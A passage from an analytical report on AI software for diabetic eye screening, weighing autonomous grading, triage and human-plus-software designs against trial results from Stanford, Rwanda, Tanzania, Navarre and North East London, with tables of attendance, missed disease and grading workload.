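| Human | Human readers | Up to 7 days | 12.0% (14 of 117) |

A threefold difference is striking, but the groups were not alike. The hybrid group consisted of patients whose images the software could not grade, and they were probably older on average. An ungradable result was also a reason for referral in this group, so some patients were asked to come in when nobody had found any disease, which gave them less reason to take a day off work.

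The human group avoids this problem, but it came first, over about 18 months from September 2019 that included the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Attendance at one university institute is also a narrow measure. In the autonomous group, 69.2% saw an ophthalmologist somewhere, about twice the share who went to the university, and most patients surveyed by phone said they had gone where their primary care doctor sent them. If those doctors changed where they referred people between the two periods, the university's share would change even if patients were no more willing to attend.

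The autonomous group didn't necessarily get an answer before leaving either, because its results took up to two days. Dow and colleagues suggest that the shorter wait may explain the difference. This is plausible, but their design can't separate the effect of the wait from the effects of everything else that changed.

A randomised trial in Rwanda comes closer to doing that. As Leigh and colleagues describe it, software read everyone's images, and the researchers then randomised 275 patients with referable disease. Half received the software's result on the spot. The other half heard by text message and phone three to five days later, after human graders had finished. Attendance was 51.5% in the first group and 39.6% in the second. The 12-point difference only just reached statistical significance and is much smaller than the difference at Stanford, but it is the best available estimate of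 the effect of speed alone.

### The trial in Tanzania

In October 2026, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) announced the results of the largest randomised trial so far (*AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*, 2026). LSHTM ran the trial with the Kilimanjaro Christian Medical Centre, and it covered 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Adnan Tufail, who supports triage in England, was among the researchers.

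In the autonomous arm, a program called SELENA+ gave the grade and the referral decision. The researchers chose it because it could work offline and had been tested on African patients. A member of the screening team told the patient the result immediately and used a script to explain what retinopathy is, that it can be treated and where to go. In the standard arm, a trainee ophthalmologist at the hospital graded the photographs, and staff gave the result and the same scripted advice by phone, typically two to four weeks after the visit.

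A third set of readers, graders from the English screening programme, decided who truly had referable disease. Two of them graded each set of images and a senior grader settled disagreements, but their grades were used only to analyse the trial. As a safeguard in the autonomous arm, trainee ophthalmologists also read all the images. If they saw referable disease where the software had not, a senior grader checked and could call the patient in. These cases were not counted as successes for the software.

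Among patients who truly had referable disease, 35.9% in the autonomous arm reached the specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the standard arm. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that those who went took an average of 10.9 days in the autonomous arm and 36.9 days in the standard arm. The 26-day difference is about as long as the wait for a human grade.

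The result is strong evidence for the whole package and weaker evidence for any one part of it. Patients in the autonomous arm got a faster result and also a conversation in person. Accuracy may also have contributed. A patient whose disease the trainee missed would never have been told to attend, yet would count as a non-attender, so if the software was the better grader, some of its advantage came from missing fewer such patients. Attendance in the control arm was also far below the 42% that Cleland and colleagues had expected from the earlier service. Part of the reason may be the eight-week limit, since patients who waited four weeks for a result had only four left to travel.

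The trial was too small to show whether more people were treated or kept their sight.

### Programmes that already reach most patients

The main objection to applying this evidence in England is that the gains come from access and speed, and England already has access. Retinal Physician reports that screening uptake there is 82.7%, compared with the 54.5% that Johns Hopkins reached after introducing the software. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers conclude that the American increases may simply reflect extra screening capacity and are unlikely to transfer. They also discount Stanford's faster results, because under the English proposal a flagged patient's images would still go to a secondary grader.

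That second point is an objection to using Stanford's evidence to support triage. It doesn't count against autonomous grading, whose supporters would answer that the secondary grader causes the delay. Whether England would gain from removing that delay depends on how many referred patients now fail to attend, and on whether speed still helps when most already attend. Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies and found that patients screened with software were 1.89 times as likely to attend as those screened without it, although they rate the certainty as low because the studies varied so much. They also conclude that the benefit shrinks where attendance is already good. Their six studies and the Tanzanian trial, set out together, suggest a slightly different pattern.

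| Setting | What patients had without the software | Attended without it | Attended with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, adults (EyeArt) | Referral for everyone, no photographs | 18.7% | 55.4% |
| US, young people | Referral for everyone, no photographs | 21.7% | 64% |
| US, Stanford | Human grading | 12.0% | 35.5% |
| Tanzania | Human grading | 18.2% | 35.9% |
| Rwanda | Human grading, result delayed | 39.6% | 51.5% |
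| China | Human grading | 58.4% | 77.8% |
| Thailand | Human grading | 70.9% or 77.3% (the review gives both) | 89.1% |

The two largest gains come from replacing a blanket referral, and they somewhat overstate the software's effect. Without the software, everyone with diabetes was told to see a specialist, whereas with it only flagged patients were, and they had a better reason to go. Among the five studies that compared software with human grading, the gain was about 12 to 24 points and did not clearly fall as attendance rose, so a well-run programme might still gain something from a faster answer. But the Chinese patients also received computer-generated treatment advice and the Thai patients received text reminders, either of which could account for the difference. A service can send reminders without changing who grades the images.

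England could also get much of the speed without autonomous grading. Under triage, patients cleared by the software could get their results before leaving. Based on EyeArt's results in North East London, that would be about half of all patients. Only flagged patients would have to wait for a human grader. Leigh and colleagues point out that human graders can also be quick if they work at the clinic or read images remotely while the patient waits. *Redesigning Clinical Pathways for Immediate Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Results* describes a project built around same-visit results, with AI interpretation only a long-term goal.

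Roughly one in six patients in England does not come for screening. A camera in a GP surgery that produces a result during a diabetes check might reach some of them, as this approach did at Johns Hopkins. None of these studies tested it in a country with an organised screening programme, and the camera's location may again matter more than whether a person or AI reads the image.

Most of these alternatives are unavailable where no screening programme exists. Triage requires secondary graders, and a same-visit human reading requires a grader on call for every clinic. Tanzania's health ministry has committed to using AI in diabetic eye screening in several regions. But software does not relieve the shortage of people who can treat the disease it finds. Even in the trial's better arm, nearly two-thirds of patients with referable disease had not reached the specialist clinic after eight weeks.

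## The case for software as second reader or adviser

Triage and autonomous grading both save labour by leaving some patients' photographs to software alone. A more cautious approach has a person grade every image set and uses software to catch what that person misses. This is appealing because people and programs tend to make different mistakes. *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images* (2023), a systematic review, found seven studies that tested software and human graders on the same images. In all seven, the software was more sensitive to referable disease but less specific.

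A service could use software as a second reader or as an adviser. The two designs differ most when the grader and the software disagree. If the software is a second reader, the disagreement goes to another person, but if it is an adviser, the disagreement goes no further unless the grader chooses to refer the patient. Software could also serve as a safety check that reads only the image sets a human grader has already called normal and sends any it flags to a secondary grader, so that it can add patients to the queue but not remove them.

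The safety check targets the weakest point of the English pathway, which is that nobody rereads the image sets graded normal. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers looked for studies of software used before human graders, so their conclusions don't cover this design.

### The arithmetic of two readers

Suppose a human grader has sensitivity *a* and the software has sensitivity *b*. Among patients with disease, the grader misses a share 1 − *a* and the software misses 1 − *b*. If their errors are independent, both miss a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of these patients. When a flag from either is enough, the combined sensitivity is therefore 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

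False alarms increase too. A healthy patient is cleared only if both readers find no disease, so the combined specificity is the product of the two specificities. When false alarms are rare, the combined false-alarm rate is close to the sum of the separate rates.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) provides real figures for the formula. On 25,326 images from Thailand's national programme, human graders had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 98% for referable disease, while the software had 97% and 96%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 hypothetical patients, of whom 500 have referable disease.

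| Who can flag a patient | Patients with disease found, of 500 | False alarms, of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Human grader alone | 370 | 190 |
| Software alone | 485 | 380 |
| Either | 496 | 562 |

Adding software to the human grader finds 126 more patients, while adding the human grader to the software finds only 11 more and brings 182 extra false alarms. These figures therefore support using software much more strongly than they support keeping the human grader. English graders miss perhaps 2–4% of referable disease, far less than the Thai graders did, so in England the software and the human grader would each add about as much to the other.

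The real gain is smaller because errors are not independent. A cataract, which clouds the lens of the eye, blurs the photograph for both readers. Suppose one in ten of the patients with disease has a cataract. The grader misses disease in 80% of the cloudy photographs and 20% of the clear ones, and the software in 21% and 1%. Their overall miss rates are still 26% and 3%, but they now both miss about nine of the 500 patients, compared with four if their errors were independent. Small or faint lesions have a similar effect, and software trained on human labels may miss some of the same signs of disease that the labellers missed.

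People and software can also respond differently to the same cataract. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), a field study in Moga, India, reports that human graders rejected 50 eyes as ungradable and that 21 of these had cataracts. None of the eyes the software rejected had a cataract. A person who marks such an image ungradable protects the patient, because the next step in England is a slit-lamp examination.

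### An independent second reader on hospital images

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested the second-reader design on 6,904 old photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had each labelled the images without seeing the software's results. The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the software and one specialist had read each image first, with another specialist settling disagreements. Two of the four authors work for VUNO, which makes the software.

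For diabetic retinopathy, this arrangement needed 1.02 human readings per image, compared with about 2.01 when two specialists read first and the third settled disagreements. The specialists working without software missed 14 of the 538 images with disease. The combinations that included software missed 17 to 22, depending on which specialists took part. Chance could explain the difference, and the comparison favours the all-human arrangement because the specialists' own labels helped set the correct answers.

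The study also shows how far the software's errors overlap with the specialists'. On its own, the software missed 37 diseased images, a sensitivity of 93.1%, although its maker had set the threshold for 99%. Arbitration recovered between 17 and 20 of the 37, or about half. Judging by how often they reported disease, the specialists each found roughly 90% of diseased images or more. If their errors had been independent of the software's, any two of them would both have recognised the disease in about 80% of the images it missed.

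Both had to recognise it because this design works as a majority vote, which is stricter than letting either reader flag a patient. If the software misses a case, the specialist reading alongside it must spot the disease and the arbitrator must agree. The same rule eliminated at least 65 of the software's 72 false alarms. The two-reader formula therefore gives the number of patients with disease who will get another look, and the service will finally refer fewer of them.

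Baek and colleagues recommend that each reader record a grade before seeing anyone else's, to prevent anchoring. English arbitration graders can see both earlier grades, so fully independent grading would require hiding these too.

### The adviser in Navarre

The longest test of software as an adviser comes from a public screening programme in northern Spain. Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, compared 19,828 patients screened before the University Hospital of Navarre introduced its own software, NaIA-RD, with 22,962 screened afterwards. Four specially trained GPs read the photographs and referred patients with more than mild retinopathy, or with ungradable images, to a second-level ophthalmologist, who decided which of them needed an examination in person.

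From July 2020, the GPs saw the software's proposal before they looked at the images. If the software proposed referral for retinopathy, it also circled the suspicious areas. When a GP accepted a proposal, the system wrote the report, which gave the GP a small incentive to agree.

Between 2018–19 and 2022–23, the rate of referral to level 2 fell by 13.3%, while the share of screened patients examined on site rose from 3.08% to 4.65%. The GPs appeared to be choosing better, although figures for July 2020 to 2023 show that they differed widely in how they used the advice.

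| GP | Image sets read | Software's referral proposals followed | Patients referred to level 2 | Patients given an on-site examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23.4% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61.2% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 86.6% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 428 | 29.1% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

All four GPs accepted at least 94.6% of the proposals not to refer. They differed over the proposals to refer, and the GP who read the most images followed the fewest of these. The GPs read random cases from the same population, so differences between their patients probably don't explain this. GP 3 sent far more patients for examination than GP 1, but also referred more who turned out not to need one.

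The before-and-after figures can't show that the software caused the improvement, because no group of GPs worked without it in the same years. Several other things changed:

- Photographs improved. By the software's own measure, the share of ungradable image sets fell from 12.2% in 2019 to 7% in 2023. Fewer patients would have needed referral for bad photographs anyway, which could account for the whole fall in referrals.
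- The pandemic disrupted screening, and patients who returned late may have had more advanced disease.
- On-site examinations had been declining since 2015 and had fallen as low as 2.58% before the software arrived, so some recovery was likely anyway. The later rate was similar to that of the programme's early years.
- GP 4 left in 2021. Because the GPs' referral rates differed so much, any change in how they shared the work would have altered the programme's averages.

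Pinto and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a control group and suggest a randomised trial. Hiding the software's proposal for a randomly chosen half of the patients would have avoided most of these problems. Even then, the number of examinations would not show whether more patients kept their sight.

A separate check in the same study is more persuasive because it does not depend on comparing periods. An ophthalmologist reread 328 image sets from 2020 and 2021 that the software had flagged for referral but a GP had graded as mild retinopathy and not referred. Without seeing the earlier grades, the ophthalmologist judged that 306 of the sets (93%) needed referral.

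This is good evidence for the software but poor evidence for using it as an adviser. The software had flagged these patients, but a GP overruled it and the pathway sent the images to nobody else. With an independent second reader, each disagreement would have gone to another person. Pinto and colleagues conclude that NaIA-RD could safely do the GPs' job. This would cut human readings from 26,318 to 6,125 but send the ophthalmologists 1.84 times as many cases. They note that the GPs never caught sight-threatening disease that the software had missed. However, if both missed a patient, nobody looked again, so the study could not detect shared errors.

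### Experiments with assisted graders

In reader experiments, the same people grade images with and without help, which provides the control that Navarre lacked. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated image-based deep learning and language models for primary diabetes care*, gave primary care doctors photographs of 500 eyes, half with referable disease. Among the urban doctors, sensitivity ranged from 37.2% to 81.6% without help and from 78.0% to 98.4% with it. Specificity also improved, and the median time per eye fell from 14.7 to 11.3 seconds. The two rounds were only a week apart, so some doctors may have remembered images. Referable disease is also far less common in a real clinic than it was in this set of photographs.

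Specialists can benefit too when the task is hard enough. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, on detecting any retinopathy, including the mildest. They were right 61.1% of the time unaided and 75.8% of the time when they saw the software's answer. The researchers had chosen images on which the software was right exactly 75% of the time, so the advice raised the ophthalmologists' accuracy to about the software's level.

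Accuracy was slightly higher, at 78.6%, when the software also drew boxes around the areas that had influenced its result. Showing the answer with boxes cut the average time per image from 15.2 to 11.7 seconds, while showing the answer alone saved no time. How a product displays its findings may therefore matter as much as its accuracy to a service that wants advisory software to save labour.

Software advice can also turn a correct reading into a wrong one. *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians* (2025) tested four doctors on several retinal diseases. With software help, their average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 64.7%. The help improved 751 readings and worsened 189, so the doctors lost about one correct answer for every four they gained. Djoumessi and colleagues found no measurable harm when their software was wrong, but their study had only six readers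 and 15 such images in each round, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In these experiments, people who were not good graders to begin with improved the most. The GPs in Navarre probably weren't good graders at first either, since they detected only 43.2% of referable patients in a small check of their earlier decisions. English graders have to score above 85% on their national test, so an adviser has much less room to improve their sensitivity.

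### Does keeping a person on every image save any work?

Critics object that these designs give up most of the labour that software could save. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested triage on what appears to be the same set of 6,904 photographs from Seoul. Under triage, doctors read only 7.3–8.0% of the images for diabetic retinopathy, whereas with software as second reader they read all of them once and about 2% twice.

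Supporters reply that the second-reader design should be compared with a service in which two people read every image, where it halves the work. Many European countries screen for breast cancer this way, and Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists working with software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with software, although that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload.

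The software in that trial marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. Most of the labour saving came from dropping the second reading for women at low risk. English eye screening could save little labour this way, because most normal image sets already get only one reading.

The table uses EyeArt's results in North East London and the same simplifications as the earlier workload calculation. It also assumes that software replaces the 10% quality-assurance sample in the second-reader and safety-check designs.

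| Per 100,000 visits | First human readings | Further human readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 41,000 | 141,000 |
| Second reader, with people rereading only disagreements | 100,000 | 21,000 | 121,000 |
| Adviser | 100,000 | 41,000 | 141,000 |
| Safety check | 100,000 | 52,000 | 152,000 |
| Filter | 54,000 | 34,000 | 88,000 |

The second-reader design saves about 14% of readings, but it saves them on the wrong patients, those whom the grader and EyeArt agree have disease. Only one person judges how serious their disease is, whereas today two people do. If a service kept the secondary grader for all these patients, its workload would be the same as with the safety check, which is higher than today's.

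An adviser saves time only if it makes each reading faster. In each of the two timed experiments, the largest reduction in reading time was about 23%. If English primary graders saved as much, the total would equal the time spent on about 23,000 first readings, half the number the filter removes. But neither figure comes from professional graders, who may already read normal images quickly.

The objection is weaker against the safety check, provided that the software looks only for referable disease. EyeArt flags about 17,000 of the 65,400 normal image sets in the calculation because it is set to pick up background changes as well. A product that reached the 96% specificity of the Thai study would flag about 2,600. Secondary graders now reread 6,500 at random, so a targeted second look could take less work than the current random one.

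Using software to select images for a second reading would probably also find more disease than random sampling. Suppose that primary graders call 300 patients with referable disease normal in every 100,000 visits, which is consistent with a 2–4% miss rate. A random 10% sample would contain about 30 of them. If software recognised only half of the 300, because it tends to miss the same difficult cases as people, it would still send 150 to a secondary grader. The service would need to keep some of the random sample, though, because it couldn't estimate an individual grader's error rate from images the software selected.

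## Missed sight-threatening disease

If software wrongly clears a patient under triage or autonomous grading, usually no one looks at the photographs until the next appointment. The number of patients with serious disease affected would depend mostly on the product. The North East London study is the best guide for England, because Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight products on the same images, from 201,438 visits by 126,365 people. According to the final human grade, 24,479 of these visits showed referable disease.

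The table turns the published percentages into approximate numbers of visits at which each product would have cleared a patient with disease.

| Product | R3 cleared, of 1,978 | R2 cleared, of 3,881 | R1M1 cleared, of 18,620 | Sensitivity for all referable disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 10 | 8 | 320 | 98.7% |
| EyeArt v3.0.0 | 12 | 8 | 410 | 98.2% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 49 | 16 | 970 | 95.8% |
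| OphtAI 2.3 | 83 | 58 | 2,400 | 89.8% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 26 | 78 | 3,000 | 87.2% |
| Remidio | 57 | 43 | 3,100 | 87.0% |
| MONA | 63 | 62 | 3,700 | 84.2% |
| Retmarker | 45 | 128 | 3,800 | 83.7% |

For every product, more than 90% of misses were R1M1 (maculopathy in an eye with only background retinopathy). Overall sensitivity therefore mainly measures how well a product detects maculopathy, and it can be a poor guide to how well the product detects the most dangerous disease, R3. OphtAI ranks fourth in overall sensitivity but cleared more patients with R3 than any other product, while DRISTi, which ranks lower, cleared fewer than a third as many.

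EyeArt and NEC flagged every R3 patient who also had maculopathy. They missed some R3 patients without it, probably because those patients' eyes show fewer signs of disease.

These figures apply only to the threshold each product used. Six of the eight had a second approved setting, meant for more severe disease, which produces fewer false alarms. At that setting, among patients with type 2 diabetes, EyeArt flagged 98.7% of R3 but only 93.8% of R1M1, and EyeCheckup AI flagged only 65.3% of R3. A service that approved EyeCheckup AI on its results in the table and then used the other setting would fail to flag about a third of its R3 patients.

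### The right human comparison

Primary graders in North East London called 95.8% of R3 patients referable. OphtAI, the least sensitive of the eight products for R3, flagged the same percentage. On this basis, Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products detected R2 and R3 at least as well as primary graders.

But this comparison unfairly favors the software when it is used for triage. If a primary grader makes the serious mistake of marking an R3 eye as R1, the images still go to a secondary grader, who may correct it. A patient is likely to get the all-clear only if the primary grader sees no retinopathy. Primary graders saw some retinopathy in 98.4% of R3 patients, so about 32 patients were at risk of a wrong all-clear, not the 83 whom the graders failed to mark as referable.

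Against that stricter figure, only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi did better than primary graders on R3. Among patients with R2, primary graders saw some retinopathy in 99.4% and missed about 23 patients. Only NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup AI did better. NEC and EyeArt thus beat primary graders on both grades, while DRISTi and EyeCheckup AI each beat them on only one, by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

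### How the reference standard favours people

The study probably overstates how well human graders perform, because it treats the final grade as the truth, and for most patients whom the primary grader calls normal, the final grade is that grader's own reading. If that reading is wrong and nobody repeats it, the study counts the patient as healthy and the reading as correct.

The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 screened patients have R3, and primary graders call 50 of them normal. The 10% quality-assurance sample sends five of the 50 to secondary graders, who find the disease. The other 45 enter the records as R0M0. The records therefore list 955 patients with R3, five of whom primary graders missed. A true miss rate of 5% looks like about 0.5%.

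This also changes the meaning of the 32 patients in North East London, who have a final grade of R3 only because somebody looked again. The random sample is not the only route to a second look. Primary graders pass on images that they can't grade or that show other eye disease, a poor letter-chart result can lead to further checks, and services reread more of a trainee's work. If the random sample had been the only route, the same arithmetic in reverse would put the primary graders' true miss rate for R3 at about 14%, which is almost certainly much too high. Some of the 32 may have been patients whose images the primary grader marked as ungradable, and who would not have been sent home. The true miss rate is probably above 1.6%, but the published data can't show by how much.

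The same gap in the records can make the software look worse, because the study counts a false alarm if the software flags one of the 45 hidden patients. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers conclude that the study may overestimate the primary graders' performance and underestimate the software's. However, a patient whom both the grader and the software miss counts as a correct all-clear for both, so shared errors make the software look better too.

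Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge the bias and compared their graders with those in South East London. Between 2014 and 2022, primary graders across the two programmes judged 96.4% of 5,773 visits with active R3 to be referable, with almost identical results in each programme. This is good evidence that the North East London graders are typical, but it doesn't measure their true miss rate, because both programmes reread only a sample of normal images.

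Heydon and colleagues cite more reassuring older work, in which an expert reading centre arbitrated on the human grades and the software's measured performance hardly changed. But experienced graders often disagree about mild maculopathy, so some of the 410 patients graded R1M1 whom EyeArt cleared may not have had the disease.

### Older patients and unclear photographs

Cataracts and small pupils make older people's retinas harder to photograph, so both human graders and software miss more disease. In the two London programmes, primary graders marked 99.4% of active R3 as referable in patients under 30 but only 91.7% in those aged 75 and over.

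The stronger products lost little sensitivity in older patients. EyeArt's sensitivity for referable disease was 99.2% in the under-30s and 97.5% in the oldest group. MONA's fell from 90.2% to 76.2%, so it would have missed almost one in four of the oldest patients with referable disease. DRISTi's rose from 79.4% to 88.9%, but it also flagged 66.4% of the oldest patients without referable disease, compared with 27.2% of the youngest. Poor photographs may explain why it flagged more of the older patients.

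Differences between ethnic groups were small for R2 and R3, but for referable disease as a whole, some of the weaker products varied more between groups. Retmarker missed 12.4% of White patients with referable disease and 19.7% of Black patients, while EyeArt missed 2.2% and 1.5%, respectively.

These sensitivities exclude patients whose images the human graders found ungradable, and 41% of those visits were by people aged 75 and over. If software classified the same images as readable and normal, these patients would not get the slit-lamp examination they have now. The published rates imply that EyeArt cleared about 220 of the 5,622 ungradable visits, NEC about 900 and MONA about 3,600. Nobody knows how many of the cleared patients had retinopathy, so they are not confirmed misses, but leaving them out of an evaluation can make a product look safer than it is.

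### Adding the letter-chart result

Graders in North East London could see each patient's letter-chart result, but the software products had only the photographs. The safeguard of sending everyone with 6/12 vision or worse to a human grader partly makes up for this disadvantage.

The rule helps most where the software is least sensitive. In the main study's *Supplementary appendix*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers (2025) report that it raised MONA's sensitivity for referable disease in the oldest group from 76.2% to 88.9%. Across all ages, MONA's sensitivity rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, and EyeArt's only from 98.2% to 98.7%.

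For EyeArt, that small rise means about 120 more patients with referable disease. To find them, people would have to read about 11,000 more image sets, or roughly 90 for each patient. With MONA, the rule would find about 950 more patients and would require about 26 readings for each.

The rule can do little for patients who have serious disease but still see well, the group it is most important to find through screening. It made little difference to detection of R2 and R3, which was already high, and its main benefit was detecting more R1M1.

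### How urgent the missed cases were

Missing active R3 is a more serious error than missing mild maculopathy. A patient with active R3 should be referred to hospital within two weeks, while one with mild maculopathy may need only another set of photographs in a few months. Rudnicka and colleagues therefore looked at what the screening programme had done with the patients each product would have cleared, excluding those with 6/12 vision or worse.

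| Product | Urgent hospital referrals for retinopathy among cleared patients | Other hospital referrals for retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 4 | 6 |
| EyeArt v3.0.0 | 5 | 6 |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 7 | 50 |
| EyeCheckup AI | 13 | 20 |
| Remidio | 17 | 43 |
| MONA | 18 | 52 |
| Retmarker | 21 | 56 |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 24 | 35 |

These referrals came from the same visits, after human graders had found the disease. None of the cases was discovered later, so they show which referrals the software would have delayed but not how the delay would have affected patients' sight.

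EyeArt would have cleared about 320 patients with referable disease and good vision, of whom only 11 went to hospital for retinopathy. Most of the missed patients in the study had new photographs taken locally after one, three or six months. If the software had cleared them, they would instead have waited a year or two for routine recall.

The percentages in the main paper make the risk look even smaller. Rudnicka and colleagues give the urgent referrals as 0.03–0.13% of 18,887 patients whom the software had cleared, but that figure appears to include all patients with referable disease and good vision, whether the software flagged them or not. No product cleared close to that many patients with referable disease.

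EyeArt's five urgent cases amount to one in about 40,000 visits, and OphtAI's 24 to one in about 8,400. Over two million screening visits a year, roughly 50 urgent referrals would be delayed with EyeArt and 240 with OphtAI, if the service also used the letter-chart rule. Human graders would miss some urgent cases too, but no comparable count exists for them.

### Earlier evidence from three English programmes

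Heydon and colleagues had tested an older version of EyeArt, v2.1, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in North East London, South East London and Gloucestershire. It flagged all 290 patients with R2 and all 172 with R3. It cleared 17 of the 1,001 with R1M1, and 78 of the 739 whose images human graders had found ungradable.

The older version caught R3 in all 172 patients who had it, but it may still miss some cases. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably consistent with the result, runs from 97.9% to 100%. If the older version had missed 0.6% of R3 cases, as v3.0.0 later did, it would still have had about a one in three chance of catching all 172. The two studies are therefore consistent, and the later one is more informative because it had over ten times as many R3 cases.

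The two studies differ more in how common disease was. Referable disease was present at 4.8% of visits in the earlier study and 12.2% in the later one. Even within North East London, the figure rose from 5.4% to 12.2%. One likely reason is that the later study covered every screening pathway, as the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers point out. It therefore probably included patients already under surveillance, who attend often and usually have disease.

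EyeArt missed about 220 patients with referable disease per 100,000 visits in the later study and about 56 in the earlier one. In routine screening every one or two years, the number could be closer to 56.

Results in the earlier study also varied by place, so a product that does well in London still needs checking elsewhere. EyeArt cleared 16.3% of patients with background retinopathy in Gloucestershire but 6.7% in South East London. It also cleared a larger share of R1M1 in Gloucestershire, although with only eight such patients the difference could be chance. Gloucestershire's patients were older on average, a larger share of them were White, and its graders and cameras were different.

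### Two-year recall and repeated misses

Since England introduced the 24-month screening interval, missed disease can go undetected for longer. Suppose a woman had a clear result last year and now has early maculopathy. If a grader finds it, she goes under surveillance or to hospital. If the software clears her, this is her second clear result in a row, and her next appointment is in two years. If it clears her again then, the following appointment will be four years after her disease first showed in a photograph.

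A primary grader's mistake would put her on the same two-year recall, but North East London has 40 graders, so someone else will probably read her next images. The software will be the same unless the manufacturer has updated it, and it may miss her disease again if whatever made it hard to recognise, such as a cataract or a very faint deposit, is still there.

How much this matters depends on how likely EyeArt is to miss the same patient again at the next visit. EyeArt cleared 2.2% of patients with R1M1. If its errors at each visit were independent, it would clear only about 0.05% of them twice in a row, or nine of the 18,620. If it always missed the same eyes, it would clear all 410 again. The real figure must be somewhere in between. The higher figure is unlikely because new photographs are never identical to the old ones and disease becomes easier to see as it gets worse.

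The data to answer this may already exist. The 126,365 people in the North East London study made 201,438 visits, so many came more than once in the two years. The published results treat each visit separately. Another analysis could follow patients whom a product wrongly cleared and see how often it flagged them at their next visit. It would include few people on the 24-month interval, because the data cover only two years.

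A service could also prevent long runs of misses by having a person read the images from every second visit when the software keeps clearing a patient. This would mean rereading about half of all cleared image sets. Rereading a random half would take the same work, but one patient in four would still have no human reading at two consecutive visits.

### Standards for how much software may miss

In North East London, six of the eight products met the English programme's 85% standard for human graders, and all eight did with the letter-chart rule. But a product that only just met that standard could miss almost 3,700 of the study's 24,479 patients with referable disease.

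The standard was reasonable for human graders because a grader who fails to call disease referable can still mark it R1, which sends the patient for a second reading. When software clears a patient, there is usually no second reading, so the same percentage permits much more harm. The programme also has no separate standard for R3. A product could miss a large share of R3 patients and still pass, because R3 accounts for only 8% of referable disease.

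Rudnicka and colleagues propose assessing R2, R3 and active R3 separately, and judging each product by the lower end of its 95% confidence interval in every relevant patient group, defined for example by age, ethnicity or eyesight. Using the lower limit helps avoid giving too much weight to a high score from a small study. The older version of EyeArt flagged all 172 patients with R3, which gives a lower limit of 97.9%. The newer version flagged 99.4% of 1,978 such patients, but its lower limit is 98.9%, so its result provides stronger assurance.

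The proposal doesn't set a pass mark, and which products pass would depend largely on the human comparison chosen. For R3, the lower limit for primary graders is 94.8% if they have to call the patient referable, and all eight products reach it. If graders only have to see some retinopathy, the limit is 97.7%, and only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi reach it. Small groups are also a problem, because the limit can be low even when graders miss no one. Primary graders called all 51 R3 patients under 30 referable, yet the lower limit was 93.0%.

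The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers used a more lenient test, counting a product as similar to human graders if the two confidence intervals overlapped. Small studies have wide intervals, which overlap more easily, so this test can favour products with weak evidence, whereas the proposal from North East London would penalise them.

The 2025 target product profile sets the bar for sensitivity at "the current state of the art". It also requires patients' outcomes to be no worse than they are now, and accuracy to be adequate across age, gender, ethnicity and type of diabetes. Macdonald, Dinnes and Maniatopoulos had planned it as a joint effort by many groups with a stake in screening. The profile is stricter than the 85% rule, but it doesn't specify whether the state of the art is one primary grader or the whole human pathway. For a patient the software clears, the fair comparison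 is with a primary grader backed by the 10% sample, since that is what the patient would otherwise have had.

Macdonald and colleagues suggest two further safeguards. One is to study which kinds of error the software makes as well as how many, because calling R3 normal does far more harm than calling R1 normal. The other is to take a larger quality-assurance sample of cleared patients.

Reading a larger sample is an inefficient way to find individual patients. With EyeArt, about one cleared patient in 230 has referable disease, so people would have to read about 230 image sets to find each one. Under the letter-chart rule, they had to read roughly 90. A sample is more useful for detecting when a product gets worse, but this takes a long time for the rarest disease. In a programme with 100,000 visits a year, EyeArt would clear about six patients with R3, and a 10% sample would probably include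 none or one of them. England would have to pool results from many programmes to monitor R3 properly.

Heydon and colleagues overestimate how much disease the sample would catch. They estimate that it would send about 50 patients with potentially referable disease to arbitration per 30,000 episodes. In their own results, the software cleared only 17 patients with confirmed referable disease, and a 10% sample would include about two of them. They seem to have used 1.7%, the share of R1M1 patients whom the software cleared, as the share of sampled patients with disease.

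### Which designs would catch a wrongly cleared patient

Patients whom the software clears get the same protection whether it acts as a filter or replaces the primary grader. The two approaches differ in what happens to flagged patients, some of whom have real disease that a reviewer may dismiss.

The table uses EyeArt's results for the 1,978 R3 visits and the primary graders' recorded miss rate, which is probably lower than their true rate.

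| Design | Who could catch an R3 patient whom the first reader clears | R3 patients who would go home |
|---|---|---|
| Today | A secondary grader, for 10% of patients | About 29 |
| Filter or replacement of the primary grader | A human grader, for 10% of patients | About 11 |
| Autonomous grading | Nobody | About 12 |
| Second reader or safety check | The other reader, for every patient | Between 0 and 12 |
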